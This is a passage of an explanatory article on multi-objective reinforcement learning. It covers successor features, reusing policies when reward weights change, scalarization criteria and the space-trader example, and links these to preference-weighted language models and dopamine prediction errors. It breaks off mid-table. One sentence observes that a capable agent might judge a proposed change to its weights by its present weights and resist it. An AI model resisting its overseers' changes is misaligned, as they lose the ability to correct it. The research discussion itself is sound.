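The animal has been hungry for weeks, with a weight of 1 on food and 0 on water, so it has always gone through the gate to the food patch. Its stored predictions of food and water are (8, 0) for the gate and (0, 2) for the puddle. When it becomes thirsty, its weights change to 0 and 1, so the gate scores 0 and the puddle scores 2. The animal drinks from the puddle and misses the stream.

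The animal's predictions are all correct for its hungry policy, under which it gets no water after going through the gate. The sum over components is therefore the exact value of going through the gate and then behaving as if still hungry. The old weights are no longer in the formula, but they still affect the result because they determined the hungry policy.

If the thirsty animal were already beyond the gate, it would choose correctly, provided it had once tried the stream. Its new weights work for the last decision of the day but fail at the one before it, which is whether to go through the gate. One trip through the gate would correct the prediction, but the animal has no reason to make that trip because the gate looks worthless.

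Letting each component assume its own best choice would not solve this. The gate's prediction would then be (8, 7), which works for an animal that is only hungry or only thirsty. But an animal that wanted both food and water would count both the food patch and the stream, the same double counting that makes separate Q-learners fail.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the limit with two tiny worlds that have the same states and moves but differ in two rewards. The difference changes the best action at one state, and therefore the correct predictions at the state before it. They conclude that an agent can use old predictions only as a starting point in a new task and must then adjust them.

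A good starting point can still help a lot. Lehnert and colleagues moved the goal of a 10 × 10 grid to a different corner every 100 attempts. An agent that learned the rewards separately from its predictions of where it would go took 34.5 steps on average to reach the goal, against 99.5 for an ordinary agent that learned totals. To get this result, they made the agent explore almost at random after every change and then gradually less. When they kept exploration at a constant 30% in another run, the agent learned the first goal but repeatedly hit the 200-step limit after the goal moved, because its old habits kept it away from the experience that would have corrected them.

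Neuroscientists have found the same limit in models of how animals plan. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that new learning about one part of a task can make the old policy useless, along with every stored prediction that assumed the agent would keep following it.

### Keeping more than one policy

The animal at the gate would have no difficulty if it also remembered what it used to do when thirsty. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_i w_i \phi_i$, where each feature $\phi_i$ plays the part of one component's reward. For a policy $\pi$, the successor features are

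$$\psi_i^{\pi}(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_{i,t+1} \,\Big|\, s, a\Big], \qquad Q_w^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \psi_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

These are the same component Q-values as before, with a label to say which policy they assume. The label matters because the agent now keeps a separate set of predictions for each of several policies, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. When the weights change, it uses a rule called generalized policy improvement:

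$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_j \sum_i w_i\, \psi_i^{\pi_j}(s,a).$$

The agent applies the new weights to each policy's stored predictions, scores each action by the highest total that any policy is predicted to get from it, and takes the action with the highest score. It repeats this at the next state, where the highest total may come from a different policy.

Suppose the animal has a second set of predictions from an earlier thirsty spell, when it went through the gate to the stream. That set predicts (0, 7) for the gate. On the new thirsty day, the gate scores 0 under the hungry set and 7 under the thirsty set. The animal uses the higher score, which beats the puddle's, so it goes to the stream without learning anything new.

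Barreto, Dabney and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_j Q^{\pi_j}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any of the totals under the new weights. With no errors, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy, whatever state the agent is in. The idea behind the proof is that the agent's chosen action, followed by the best stored policy, would do at least as well as any stored policy would do from the start, and choosing in the same way at the next state can only raise the total further. Errors can add up, however. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 in the totals could cost the agent as much as 2.

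The new policy can be better than all the policies it came from. Suppose there is also a berry bush beside a spring beyond the gate, worth (6, 6), and the animal now weights food and water at 0.5 each. The gate scores 4 under the hungry set and 3.5 under the thirsty set, while the puddle scores 1, so the animal goes through the gate. There the food patch scores 4, the stream 3.5 and the bush 6, so the animal goes to the bush, which neither stored policy did.

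It can also fall short of the best policy. If there were also a meadow worth (5, 5) outside the gate, the animal would go there, because 5 beats the gate's 4. It would do better than either stored policy but miss the 6 available at the bush. No stored policy goes through the gate to the bush, so the animal's predictions for the gate don't include that option. The commuting agent has the same limitation. Barreto, Hou and colleagues show it combining known routes into a better one that visits both cafés, but it would never go from the first café to the second unless a known route already joined them.

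A second theorem limits the loss when the new weights are close to weights for which the agent has already learned the best policy. The loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature list and $\lVert w - w_j \rVert$ is the distance between the new weights and a set of old ones. Take exact predictions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\phi_{\max} = 1$. If an animal with the hungry weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) becomes slightly thirstier, at (0.55, 0.25, 0.2), the distance is 0.07 and it can lose at most 1.4. If it goes straight to the thirsty weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the limit rises to 11.3. When rewards are never negative, no policy could earn more than 6.6 under those weights, so a limit of 11.3 guarantees nothing. For large changes of mind, an agent has to rely on having stored a suitable policy.

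In practice the method does better than these worst cases. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues had agents cross four rooms full of objects while the rewards for three types of object changed at random every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. The agents with successor features averaged more than twice the return of a baseline that also reused its old policies, which itself earned about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated robotic arm trained on 4 target positions also improved at reaching 8 others. The designers had given the agent a feature for its distance from each of the 12 targets, which makes this improvement less surprising.

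Barreto, Hou and colleagues tested the method with an agent that had learned one policy for collecting coffee and another for collecting food. When they asked it to collect coffee and avoid food, it immediately did reasonably well, though it had never learned to avoid anything. An ordinary Q-learner that learned the task from scratch started very badly but eventually overtook it.

How much an agent can reweight depends on what it predicts. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two main limitations of successor features. The features must be defined beforehand, so they may leave out something important, and successor features do not directly supply the best policy for a new reward. An agent can avoid the first limitation by predicting how often it will visit every place in its world, which lets it value any reward that depends on place, but this takes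 a lot of memory. *Reward Bases*, a neuroscience model that stores one value for each type of reward, performs as well as such an agent when the values of outcomes change, with much less computation. In a room of 36 squares with three types of object, *Reward Bases* stores 108 predictions, while the agent that predicts visits to every square stores 1,296.

People may also reuse old policies. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* fits generalized policy improvement to people's choices on tasks with new rewards. In that experiment, a version that can use every policy from the training tasks makes the same predictions as a full planner. A version that keeps only the best policy for each training task makes different predictions, so the experimenters could distinguish it from both.

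### What comes to mind

Generalized policy improvement scores every available action. That is easy when there are three places to go, but impossible when the options are all the plans a person might think of. In Byrnes's design, the policy proposes a few ideas and the critic scores them. Changing the weights changes only the critic, while the policy has already learned from years of errors combined under the old weights.

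In the thought experiment, jokes and football still occur to the person who no longer cares about admiration, and the person may carry on with some of them out of habit. But Byrnes expects that as soon as the person considers telling a joke, the idea will seem unappealing. Errors computed with the new weights then gradually update the policy, making the old ideas less likely to come up. Byrnes thinks this delay is acceptable in a safety measure. In his view, advanced AI systems are dangerous mainly when they think of clever plans that their designers did not foresee, and such thinking would almost certainly involve consulting the critic.

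Changing the critic's weights works better for stopping an agent than for redirecting it. Suppose the policy of a long-hungry animal proposes the field 95% of the time, the stream 4% and the burrow 1%. The animal becomes thirsty and considers three proposals before it acts. With the thirsty weights from earlier, the critic correctly scores the stream at 5.4 and the field at 2.8, but the chance that the stream is among the three proposals is only about 12%. If it isn't, the animal usually goes to the field, because the critic can only choose among the options proposed. Considering 20 proposals would raise the chance to 56% but would take longer. This limitation does little harm if the aim is to make an agent stop doing something, since the critic can reject that action each time the policy proposes it.

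### Is one reward enough?

The flexibility of separate predictions is also part of a dispute over whether an intelligent agent needs more than one reward signal. In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that all of intelligence can be understood as serving to maximize reward. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that solutions to special cases usually don't generalize, while a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

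An agent with one reward can be very flexible if thirst is part of its state and a drink brings a larger reward on thirsty days. An animal that has learned totals for thirsty days does better at the gate than the animal that reweights, because those totals are based on going on to the stream. An animal whose needs change often gains by learning to predict food and water separately, so such predictions could develop without a designer to build them in.

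*Scalar reward is not enough*, the reply by Peter Vamplew and eleven colleagues, argues that an agent that can handle any number of rewards is more general than one built for a single reward, because it can also handle a single reward. The reply also argues that an agent that has seen only a single combined reward has no basis for changing its behavior when that reward changes significantly. This matters most when people set the weights. Vamplew and colleagues don't expect anyone to specify an AI system's rewards correctly at the first attempt, and they expect priorities to change during its lifetime.

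In one proposal, the system first learns a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs, then chooses one that suits its current instructions. If its overseers dislike the outcome, they can have it switch to another policy without retraining. The system needs more training only if its predictions were poor, and a redesign only if an objective was missing. With any such scheme, a capable agent might judge a proposed change by its present weights and resist it.

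Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one reward could in theory develop separate predictions for itself. They object that it would have to modify its own internal structure, and they think it more practical to build the structure in. In the four-room experiment, one version of the agent received the correct features, while others learned theirs from the first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features also did well, and seemed to reach good performance sooner. That favors Silver's side, but the rewards changed between tasks. If the rewards for different types of object had stayed in the same proportions, the agent could not have worked out from the combined reward alone how much came from each type.

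An agent may not need separate rewards for needs it can sense and has often experienced. It does need something like them when the weights change in a way it has never experienced, as when its designers change their minds. But separate rewards are not enough, since the animal at the gate received food and water separately and still went to the puddle. To adapt almost immediately, as Vamplew and colleagues describe, an agent must also have learned policies for other weights, which takes either more experience or more use of the same experience.

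### Choosing the weights when a model writes

Adapting a language model to its users raises the same problem. One user wants short answers, another wants explanations for a beginner, and a third wants something in between. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) defines the task as producing a response that depends on both the prompt and the user's preference weights, without retraining the model.

The simplest method is to combine the rewards before training and train one model for each set of weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, this takes 66 models for three objectives and 1,001 for five. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an approach that trains one specialist model for each objective and combines the specialists when a user makes a request, which takes only three or five training runs.

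The Rewarded Soup method combines specialists by averaging their parameters, using the user's weights. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one specialist, but it may not behave like an average of the specialists. For example, if a model outputs the product of its two parameters, specialists with parameters (4, 0) and (0, 4) both output 0. Averaging their parameters equally gives (2, 2), so the combined model outputs 4.

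Another method, MOD, combines the specialists' predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a specialist in short answers gives a 60% chance to ending the answer here, and a specialist in thorough answers gives it 10%. If the mixture is a plain weighted average, equal weights give a 35% chance of stopping, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 50%. The user can change the weights in the middle of a sentence, but every specialist has to run for every token. *Merge and Guide* (2025) first merges the specialists into one model, then uses a guidance model to adjust the merged model's scores for each possible next token.

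The method most similar to the animal with separate Q-values keeps one general model and adds a small evaluator for each preference. Each evaluator scores the possible next tokens, and the system adds these scores, weighted by preference, to the general model's scores. Suppose the general model gives "for example" a score of −1 and "in short" a score of −2. The evaluator for brevity gives them 0 and 3, and the evaluator for beginners gives them 2 and 0. With weights of 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on beginners, "for example" totals −0.4 and "in short" totals 0.1, so the system chooses "in short" and begins to conclude. With the weights reversed, the totals are 0.4 and −1.1, so it gives an example instead. *MATO* (2026) objects that this method needs a trained evaluator for each preference, which takes a lot of training when users' preferences change and new objectives appear. Methods that require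 designers to define features beforehand have the same problem.

Methods that combine specialists may also have a gate problem. The best answer for a user who wants brevity and simplicity might open with a comparison, while one specialist would open with the conclusion and the other with definitions. Each specialist predicts the next token based on how it would write the answer itself, so the mixture might give the comparison a low score, even though a model trained for this user would have learned to begin with it.

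The remaining method avoids this by training one model that takes the weights as an input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that developers usually train such a model to do well on average over all possible weights, which can leave some users with poor results. A model that scores 9, 9 and 3 for three users has a better average than one that scores 6 for each. The paper therefore proposes training on an adversarial distribution of weights, which usually concentrates practice where a model does worst. A model that takes the weights as an input resembles the animal that treats thirst as part of its state. The model learns during training from one combined reward for each answer and need not keep separate predictions, yet it responds to new weights as soon as the user enters them.

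## When the scalarization function is not a weighted sum

Changing the weights changes how much each component counts, but the function is still a weighted sum. With fixed weights, a weighted sum gives the same totals whether an agent applies it before or after averaging over possible outcomes. Most other functions don't, so the agent's choice may depend on when it combines the components, even if the function and predictions stay the same.

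### Averaging first or last

Suppose an animal needs both food and water, and scores each day by the smaller of the two amounts it finds. It can go to a valley, where it finds (10, 0) on half of all days and (0, 10) on the other half, or to a spring, where it always finds (3, 3).

If the animal predicts food and water separately and applies the rule to the predictions, the valley's average yield of (5, 5) scores 5, against 3 for the spring. If the animal scores each possible day and then averages the scores, the spring still scores 3, but the valley scores 0 because every day there leaves the animal without food or without water.

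Researchers call the first criterion scalarized expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarized returns (ESR). If $G$ is the list of total rewards and $S$ is the scalarization function, the two are

$$\text{SER: } S(E[G]) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } E[S(G)].$$

No weighted sum of food and water would make the animal choose the spring, because with any weights that add up to 1 the valley scores 5 and the spring 3. Keeping food and water separate until the moment of choice doesn't help if the animal stores only averages. A meadow that reliably gave (5, 5) would produce the same two predictions as the valley, yet the meadow scores 5 every day. To use the second criterion, the animal must predict either the score itself or the probability of each combination of food and water.

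The right criterion depends on whether good days can make up for bad ones. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes large numbers of videos every day with a patient who will have a treatment once. The company can go by its average power use, throughput and delay, but the patient has only one outcome. An animal that can store food and water for weeks is more like the company, and one that dies after a day without water is more like the patient.

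### Scoring each moment

An agent can also apply the rule to each reward as it arrives and add up the results, a criterion Mertens and colleagues call returns of scalarized rewards. All three criteria can be compared by splitting the day in two and adding a round trip, with food in the morning and water in the afternoon.

| Plan | Morning, then afternoon | Rule applied to average totals | Rule applied to each day's total | Rule applied to each half-day |
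|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | (5, 0) twice or (0, 5) twice | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Round trip | (4, 0), then (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Spring | (1.5, 1.5) twice | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each criterion picks a different plan. With equal weights on food and water, the valley would score 5, the round trip 4 and the spring 3 in every column.

In the comments on Smith and colleagues' essay, Roland Pihlakas, who built the loss-magnifying agent with Smith, said he thought transforming rewards was more cautious than transforming Q-values and fairer to individual moments, but that it makes the agent learn more slowly.

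Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, found that the rule that learned fastest turns a gain $x$ into $\ln(x+1)$ and a loss (negative $x$) into $1 - e^{-x}$, so a loss of 3 becomes about −19. Under this rule, the score depends on whether the agent adds rewards before or after transforming them. If an action brings rewards of 2, 2 and −3 on one component, adding them first gives a total of 1 and a score of 0.7, while transforming each one first gives a score of −16.9.

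But transforming rewards is sometimes less cautious than transforming totals. Ten losses of 0.5 score −6.5 if the agent transforms each one, and −147 if it adds them up before transforming. So transforming totals is better at guarding against small harms that build up, though transforming rewards still guards against single shocks. The team transformed only Q-values in its experiments, so they don't test Pihlakas's point about the speed of learning.

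Some problems involve both kinds of harm. Mertens and colleagues simulate a company that assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic materials every day for a month. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus some noise. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always takes the most toxic task, that worker's dose is safe each day, at about 17.5, but adds up to a harmful 525 over the month.

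The agent that scored each day kept the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The one that scored each month's total rotated them so that everyone's total stayed near 400, though some workers went over the daily limit at times. The one that scored average monthly totals rotated the two most skilled workers and gave the least skilled one much of the most toxic work, at about 56 a day. This can raise the score because the harm curve flattens at high doses, so further exposure hardly affects the score of a worker already far over the limit. A fourth agent, which multiplied the three scores, gave the same worker an even larger share of the exposure. Each agent used a different learning algorithm and had only three runs, so the algorithms may account for some of the differences.

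### Remembering the morning

Agents that learn values from prediction errors rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For a fixed policy, the equation still holds for food and for water separately, but not for the score, which is the smaller of the two. On the round trip, the score is 0 in the morning and 0 in the afternoon but 4 for the whole day, so an agent can't learn the day's score by adding a score for now to a score for later.

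The best action can then depend on the past as well as on the present state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) contains an example that is easy to adapt to the animal. In the morning the animal finds either 4 food or 4 water, with equal chance, and ends up in the same place either way. In the afternoon it can collect 4 of either one. If it remembers the morning, it collects whichever it lacks and scores 4 every day. If it chooses by its present location alone, it collects the wrong one half the time and averages 2.

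Memory matters here because the animal scores each day separately. If it scored its average totals instead, it would not need memory and could choose by coin toss every afternoon. Food and water would each average 4, for a score of 4, although half of its days would end at (8, 0) or (0, 8).

The usual solution is an augmented state, which includes the reward collected so far. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces the idea to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who showed that an agent limiting the average cost of its worst outcomes needs only a running total of past costs, not its whole history.

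With an augmented state, scoring each episode becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, define a new reward for this purpose,

$$\tilde r = S(C + r) - S(C),$$

where $C$ is the list of rewards collected so far and $r$ is the list that just arrived. If the morning brought (4, 0), then 4 water in the afternoon earns min(4, 4) − min(4, 0) = 4. If the morning brought (0, 4), the same water earns min(0, 8) − min(0, 4) = 0. Over a whole episode without discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to $S(G)$. Any standard algorithm can then learn from them.

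Augmenting the state makes the learning problem larger. If food and water can each take any whole-number value from 0 to 10, the animal needs predictions for 121 versions of every place. Vamplew and Foale also describe a practical problem that they say earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning, but an agent with an augmented state has to keep measuring them to know what it has collected. Robots that learn to fold clothes or handle fluids may get their rewards from thermal cameras and motion-capture equipment that won't be available where the robots are put to work.

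A learned model of the reward can replace the missing sensors, but it predicts averages. It would predict (2, 2) every morning, a reward that never occurs, and the animal would go back to choosing wrongly half the time. The animal would then do better to take a guaranteed (3, 3). Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that designers who expect to lose the reward signal train the agent on the model's estimates from the start.

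### The space trader

Memory does not solve the problem for an agent that scores its average totals. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a trader who delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment, with three possible routes each way.

| Journey | Route | Chance of getting through | Time if successful | Time if not | Average time |
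|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – | 10 |
| Back | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Back | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent receives one reward for time and another for success, which is 1 if it gets home and 0 otherwise. It should take as little time as possible, provided that at least 88% of its trips succeed. Of the nine fixed policies, the best is to go out directly and come back indirectly. This policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 units on average.

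An agent that learns Q-values and applies the threshold in each state doesn't find this policy. On the far planet, it rejects the teleporter, whose chance of success is below 88%, and chooses the direct route home over the indirect one because both meet the threshold and the direct one is faster. With a direct return, the overall chance of success is 90% for going out indirectly, 81% for going out directly and 76.5% for teleporting out, so the agent goes out indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time, as the best policy does, but takes 19.9 units.

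The agent makes its mistake on the far planet. The threshold allows 12 failures in every 100 trips. Going out directly uses 10 of them, so the return has to be safe. Going out indirectly uses none, which leaves room for a riskier return. The right choice on the far planet therefore depends on how many trips fail on the way out. The agent can't work this out from its collected reward, because the success reward is still 0 when it arrives by either route.

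Vamplew and colleagues credit the underlying analysis to planning researchers. In a 2007 example by Bryce and others, the planner must find the lowest-cost plan that succeeds at least 60% of the time. There is a 20% chance that it reaches a state with two options, one that costs 50 and always succeeds and one that costs 10 and succeeds 50% of the time. Otherwise, its only useful option costs 30 and succeeds 75% of the time. The lowest-cost acceptable plan uses the 50% option, because the case is rare and overall success is still 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70%. A planner that applied the 60% threshold to each case separately would reject that option.

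Switching to expected scalarized returns would not help the trader. A single trip either succeeds or fails, so the agent would have to make every trip safe, and that takes 22 units.

### Attempts at a repair

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 runs of the trader, with 20,000 trips in each. The standard method ended with the best policy in only one run. In 13 runs it ended with the predicted wrong policy, and in two with a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time.

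Noise caused those last two failures. An ordinary agent that slightly misjudges two options loses little, because it confuses them only when their values are close. Near a threshold, though, a small error can make an unacceptable option look acceptable. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, the noise faded and all 20 runs ended with the predicted wrong policy, so the single success had been luck.

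They then tried three changes, each with a fixed and a shrinking learning rate.

| Change | Best policy, fixed rate | Best policy, shrinking rate | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of −1 for every failed trip | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 with a fixed rate after they added a stop on the direct route |
| Estimate the results of trips that never reach the current state | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 at either rate after they swapped the times of the two journeys |
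| Commit to a whole policy before leaving | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states |

The reward of −1 works because it includes the risk of the outward journey in the collected reward. The agent arrives with an average of −0.1 if it went directly and 0 if it went indirectly, so it can choose its return based on how it got there. With an extra stop on the way, the penalty falls on a different step and the agent again arrives with 0. Committing to a whole policy removes the cause of the problem, but three routes and 20 states would give about 3.5 billion policies.

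Later methods still judge a policy as a whole but avoid listing every policy. Kim and colleagues optimize how often the agent takes each action in each state. The agent's average total for each reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so if the scalarization function is concave, meaning that it scores the average of two outcomes at least as high as the average of their scores, any local optimum is also a global one. By adding the reward collected so far to the state, they can also score each episode, average the scores and apply a second concave function to the averages. Their method learns from a fixed set of recorded experience.

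Optimizing the whole policy can also show that the best policy is random. Vamplew and colleagues note that a trader who teleports out 65% of the time, goes out indirectly otherwise, and always returns indirectly succeeds on 90.25% of trips and takes 13.2 units, which beats the best fixed policy on both counts. Teleporting out 80% of the time instead gives a success rate of exactly 88% and takes 11.2 units. A designer who wants consistent deliveries may still prefer the fixed policy.

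Tercan and Prabhu instead handle thresholds by adjusting the policy directly, in the direction that improves the most important unmet objective while protecting the ones above it. Small samples can also bias the estimated score. After two days in the valley, the animal's average yield is (10, 0) a quarter of the time, (0, 10) a quarter of the time and (5, 5) otherwise. The expected score of that average is 2.5, although the true score is 5. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the slow learning of earlier methods to this kind of bias. It proves that policy-gradient methods can overcome the bias, so that halving the error takes roughly four times as much experience, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

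### One objective or one reward

An agent that applies its scalarization function $S$ to each reward as it arrives is an ordinary agent with the reward $S(r)$, so it fits Byrnes's description, single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The description also fits an agent that scores each episode, provided that the state includes the rewards collected so far.

With scalarized expected returns, no scalar reward signal can replace a scalarization function like the smaller-of-two rule, even for an agent that remembers everything. An ordinary agent scores a policy by its average return, so if it tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, the mixture's score must be halfway between theirs. Suppose one policy always returns (10, 0) and the other always returns (0, 10). Under the smaller-of-two rule each scores 0, but the mixture averages (5, 5) and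 scores 5. The agent still maximizes one number, so "single-objective" is a fair description, but that number depends on the policy as a whole and can't be broken up into rewards for single steps.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result for agents that judge policies by their average totals. If any single reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies in the same order as the agent's rule, then some weighted sum of the components does too. So, except in trivial cases, no such reward can reproduce the rankings produced by strict priorities, thresholds or the smaller-of-two rule. The proof concerns the whole ranking, and a designer can still make any one fixed policy the best by rewarding the agent only for following it. Skalse and Abate consider the ranking more important because a learning agent rarely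 finds the best policy in a complex world, so it needs a reward that ranks imperfect policies correctly.

An agent may not learn the best policy even when that policy maximizes its reward, because a worse policy can maximize it too. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, tossing a coin between the first two gives average totals of (15, 15), the best possible under the smaller-of-two rule. An ordinary agent with weights of one half each values this policy at 15, but it also values always choosing (3, 0) at 15. If it settles on always choosing (3, 0), its totals are (30, 0) and it scores 0 under the smaller-of-two rule, while always choosing (1, 1) would have scored 10. Park and colleagues solve this by adding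 a small bonus for randomness, which makes the agent split its choices evenly between the two tied actions.

An agent that applies a rule to its Q-values when it selects an action, as Smith's does, may not maximize that rule over whole policies. The space trader applies its threshold rule in every state and follows a policy that takes 19.9 units, but the same rule applied to whole policies ranks a 14.5-unit policy above it. Modeling the trader as a single-objective agent that maximizes $S(V)$ would therefore predict the wrong route.

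## Where brains combine values

The space trader applies its threshold in every state because its designers programmed it to. For an animal, neuroscientists have to infer from recordings and behavior where the brain combines its predictions of food, water and danger. They study the signals that train these predictions and the activity that leads up to a choice. The two may give different answers, because a brain could learn about food and water from separate prediction errors and still rank its options on one scale, or learn from one overall error and choose without giving any option a value.

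### One error for everything

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, which affects how other neurons learn, across large parts of the forebrain. On the classic account, short bursts of firing in these neurons carry the prediction error $\delta$. This account goes back to a 1997 paper, whose story was retold in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Experimenters recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, while monkeys learned that a flash of light came before a bit of apple or juice. At first the neurons fired in response to the juice but not the light. After training, they fired in response to the light.

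The formula for $\delta$ gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 before learning. Once the monkey predicts juice from the light, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons should go quiet.

Several findings suggested that the whole brain receives the same prediction error. There are few dopamine neurons, each branches widely, and the dopamine they release spreads beyond their synapses. Most of the neurons in early recordings also responded alike. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, still describes the prediction error response as stereotyped, varying between neurons in only one number.

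If the brain combined the components of value early, a shortfall of food could cancel a gain in safety, leaving both predictions uncorrected.

However, the anatomy could allow different regions of the striatum, the main structure that dopamine trains, to receive different errors. *Reward Bases* cites estimates that dopamine is concentrated enough to act only within about a thousandth of a millimeter of where a neuron releases it, and that one neuron's branches reach on average 2.7% of the striatum on their side of the brain. About 37 neurons could therefore cover the striatum on that side without overlapping.

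### Neurons that specialize

In *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) looked for such differences in 20 mice. Each mouse ran down a virtual corridor where towers appeared on the left and right, then turned to one side at the end. Turning toward the side with more towers earned a drop of water, and the mice chose correctly 77.6% of the time. The researchers used a lens implanted above the midbrain to watch 303 dopamine neurons, which lit up when active.

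While the mice were in the corridor, the neurons' responses varied widely. Movement affected 137 of them, position in the corridor 91, and the towers 77. The neurons fell into five groups, each responding most to a different variable, and neighbors tended to belong to the same group. Most of the neurons responded similarly to the outcome. The reward affected 232 of them, and nearly all of these were more active when the mice received water than when they did not.

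This variety came from differences in the evidence each neuron responded to, not from separate reward components. The mice were working only for water, so the neurons can't have been dividing up food, water and safety.

One explanation is the feature-specific model. Suppose the brain's prediction is a sum of $N$ parts, $V = \sum_i V_i$, where each part depends on different features of the situation, such as towers on the left or distance along the corridor. Each group of dopamine neurons then computes the error for its own part and receives an equal share of the reward:

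$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s), \qquad \sum_i \delta_i = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \delta.$$

With two groups and no discounting, a tower on the left might raise the first group's part of the value from 0.2 to 0.5 and leave the second group's part at 0.3. The first group's error is then 0.3 and the second's is 0, so the groups respond differently in the corridor. When the water arrives, each group's error includes half of the reward, so both respond.

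The model also implies that a neuron's response to a tower should depend on whether the tower makes a reward more likely. A later analysis of Engelhard and colleagues' recordings found that neurons that preferred towers on one side responded much more strongly when that side was already ahead, and another tower there therefore made a reward more likely. A neuron that merely detected towers would not be expected to do this.

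These separate errors add up to one total, and the reward is a single number. If the mouse stopped being thirsty, all the parts would be wrong at once. Separate errors could still help with credit assignment. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* found neurons in four areas of the monkey brain that signaled errors specific to one feature of the object the monkey was attending to, most often the feature that determined the reward. These signals appeared shortly after errors that were not specific to any feature.

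The source of the specialized signals is less clear. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) describes dopamine signals tied to visual features, as the model would predict, but notes that they could come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes vision, rather than from the circuits that learn values.

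Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the classic account of dopamine still holds. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call its original form "probably too simple". *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on new experiments, argues that the responses do follow prediction errors if those errors are computed from what the animal believes is happening. This defends the formula for $\delta$, but a brain could apply that formula to one kind of reward or to several.

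### One error or several

*Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area* (Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether dopamine neurons draw on one running prediction or several. Eight rats sniffed an odor that indicated which of two wells to visit. One well gave a drop of chocolate or vanilla milk after half a second, and the other gave a drop of the other flavor after three seconds. Both wells also gave a drop of water at five seconds. The rats liked the two flavors equally, so a rat expecting chocolate could be surprised by vanilla without being disappointed.

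Every so often the researchers swapped the delays, so that a well that had delivered milk late now delivered it early. Sometimes the flavor changed too. The informative moment is three seconds in, when the old drop would have come and nothing does. The last row of the table gives the average change in firing at that moment, in spikes per second, for the 120 dopamine neurons that responded to reward. It compares the first trial after the swap with the last trials of the block.

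| | Same flavor, now early | Other flavor, now early |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction that runs on regardless | Drop in firing | Drop in firing |
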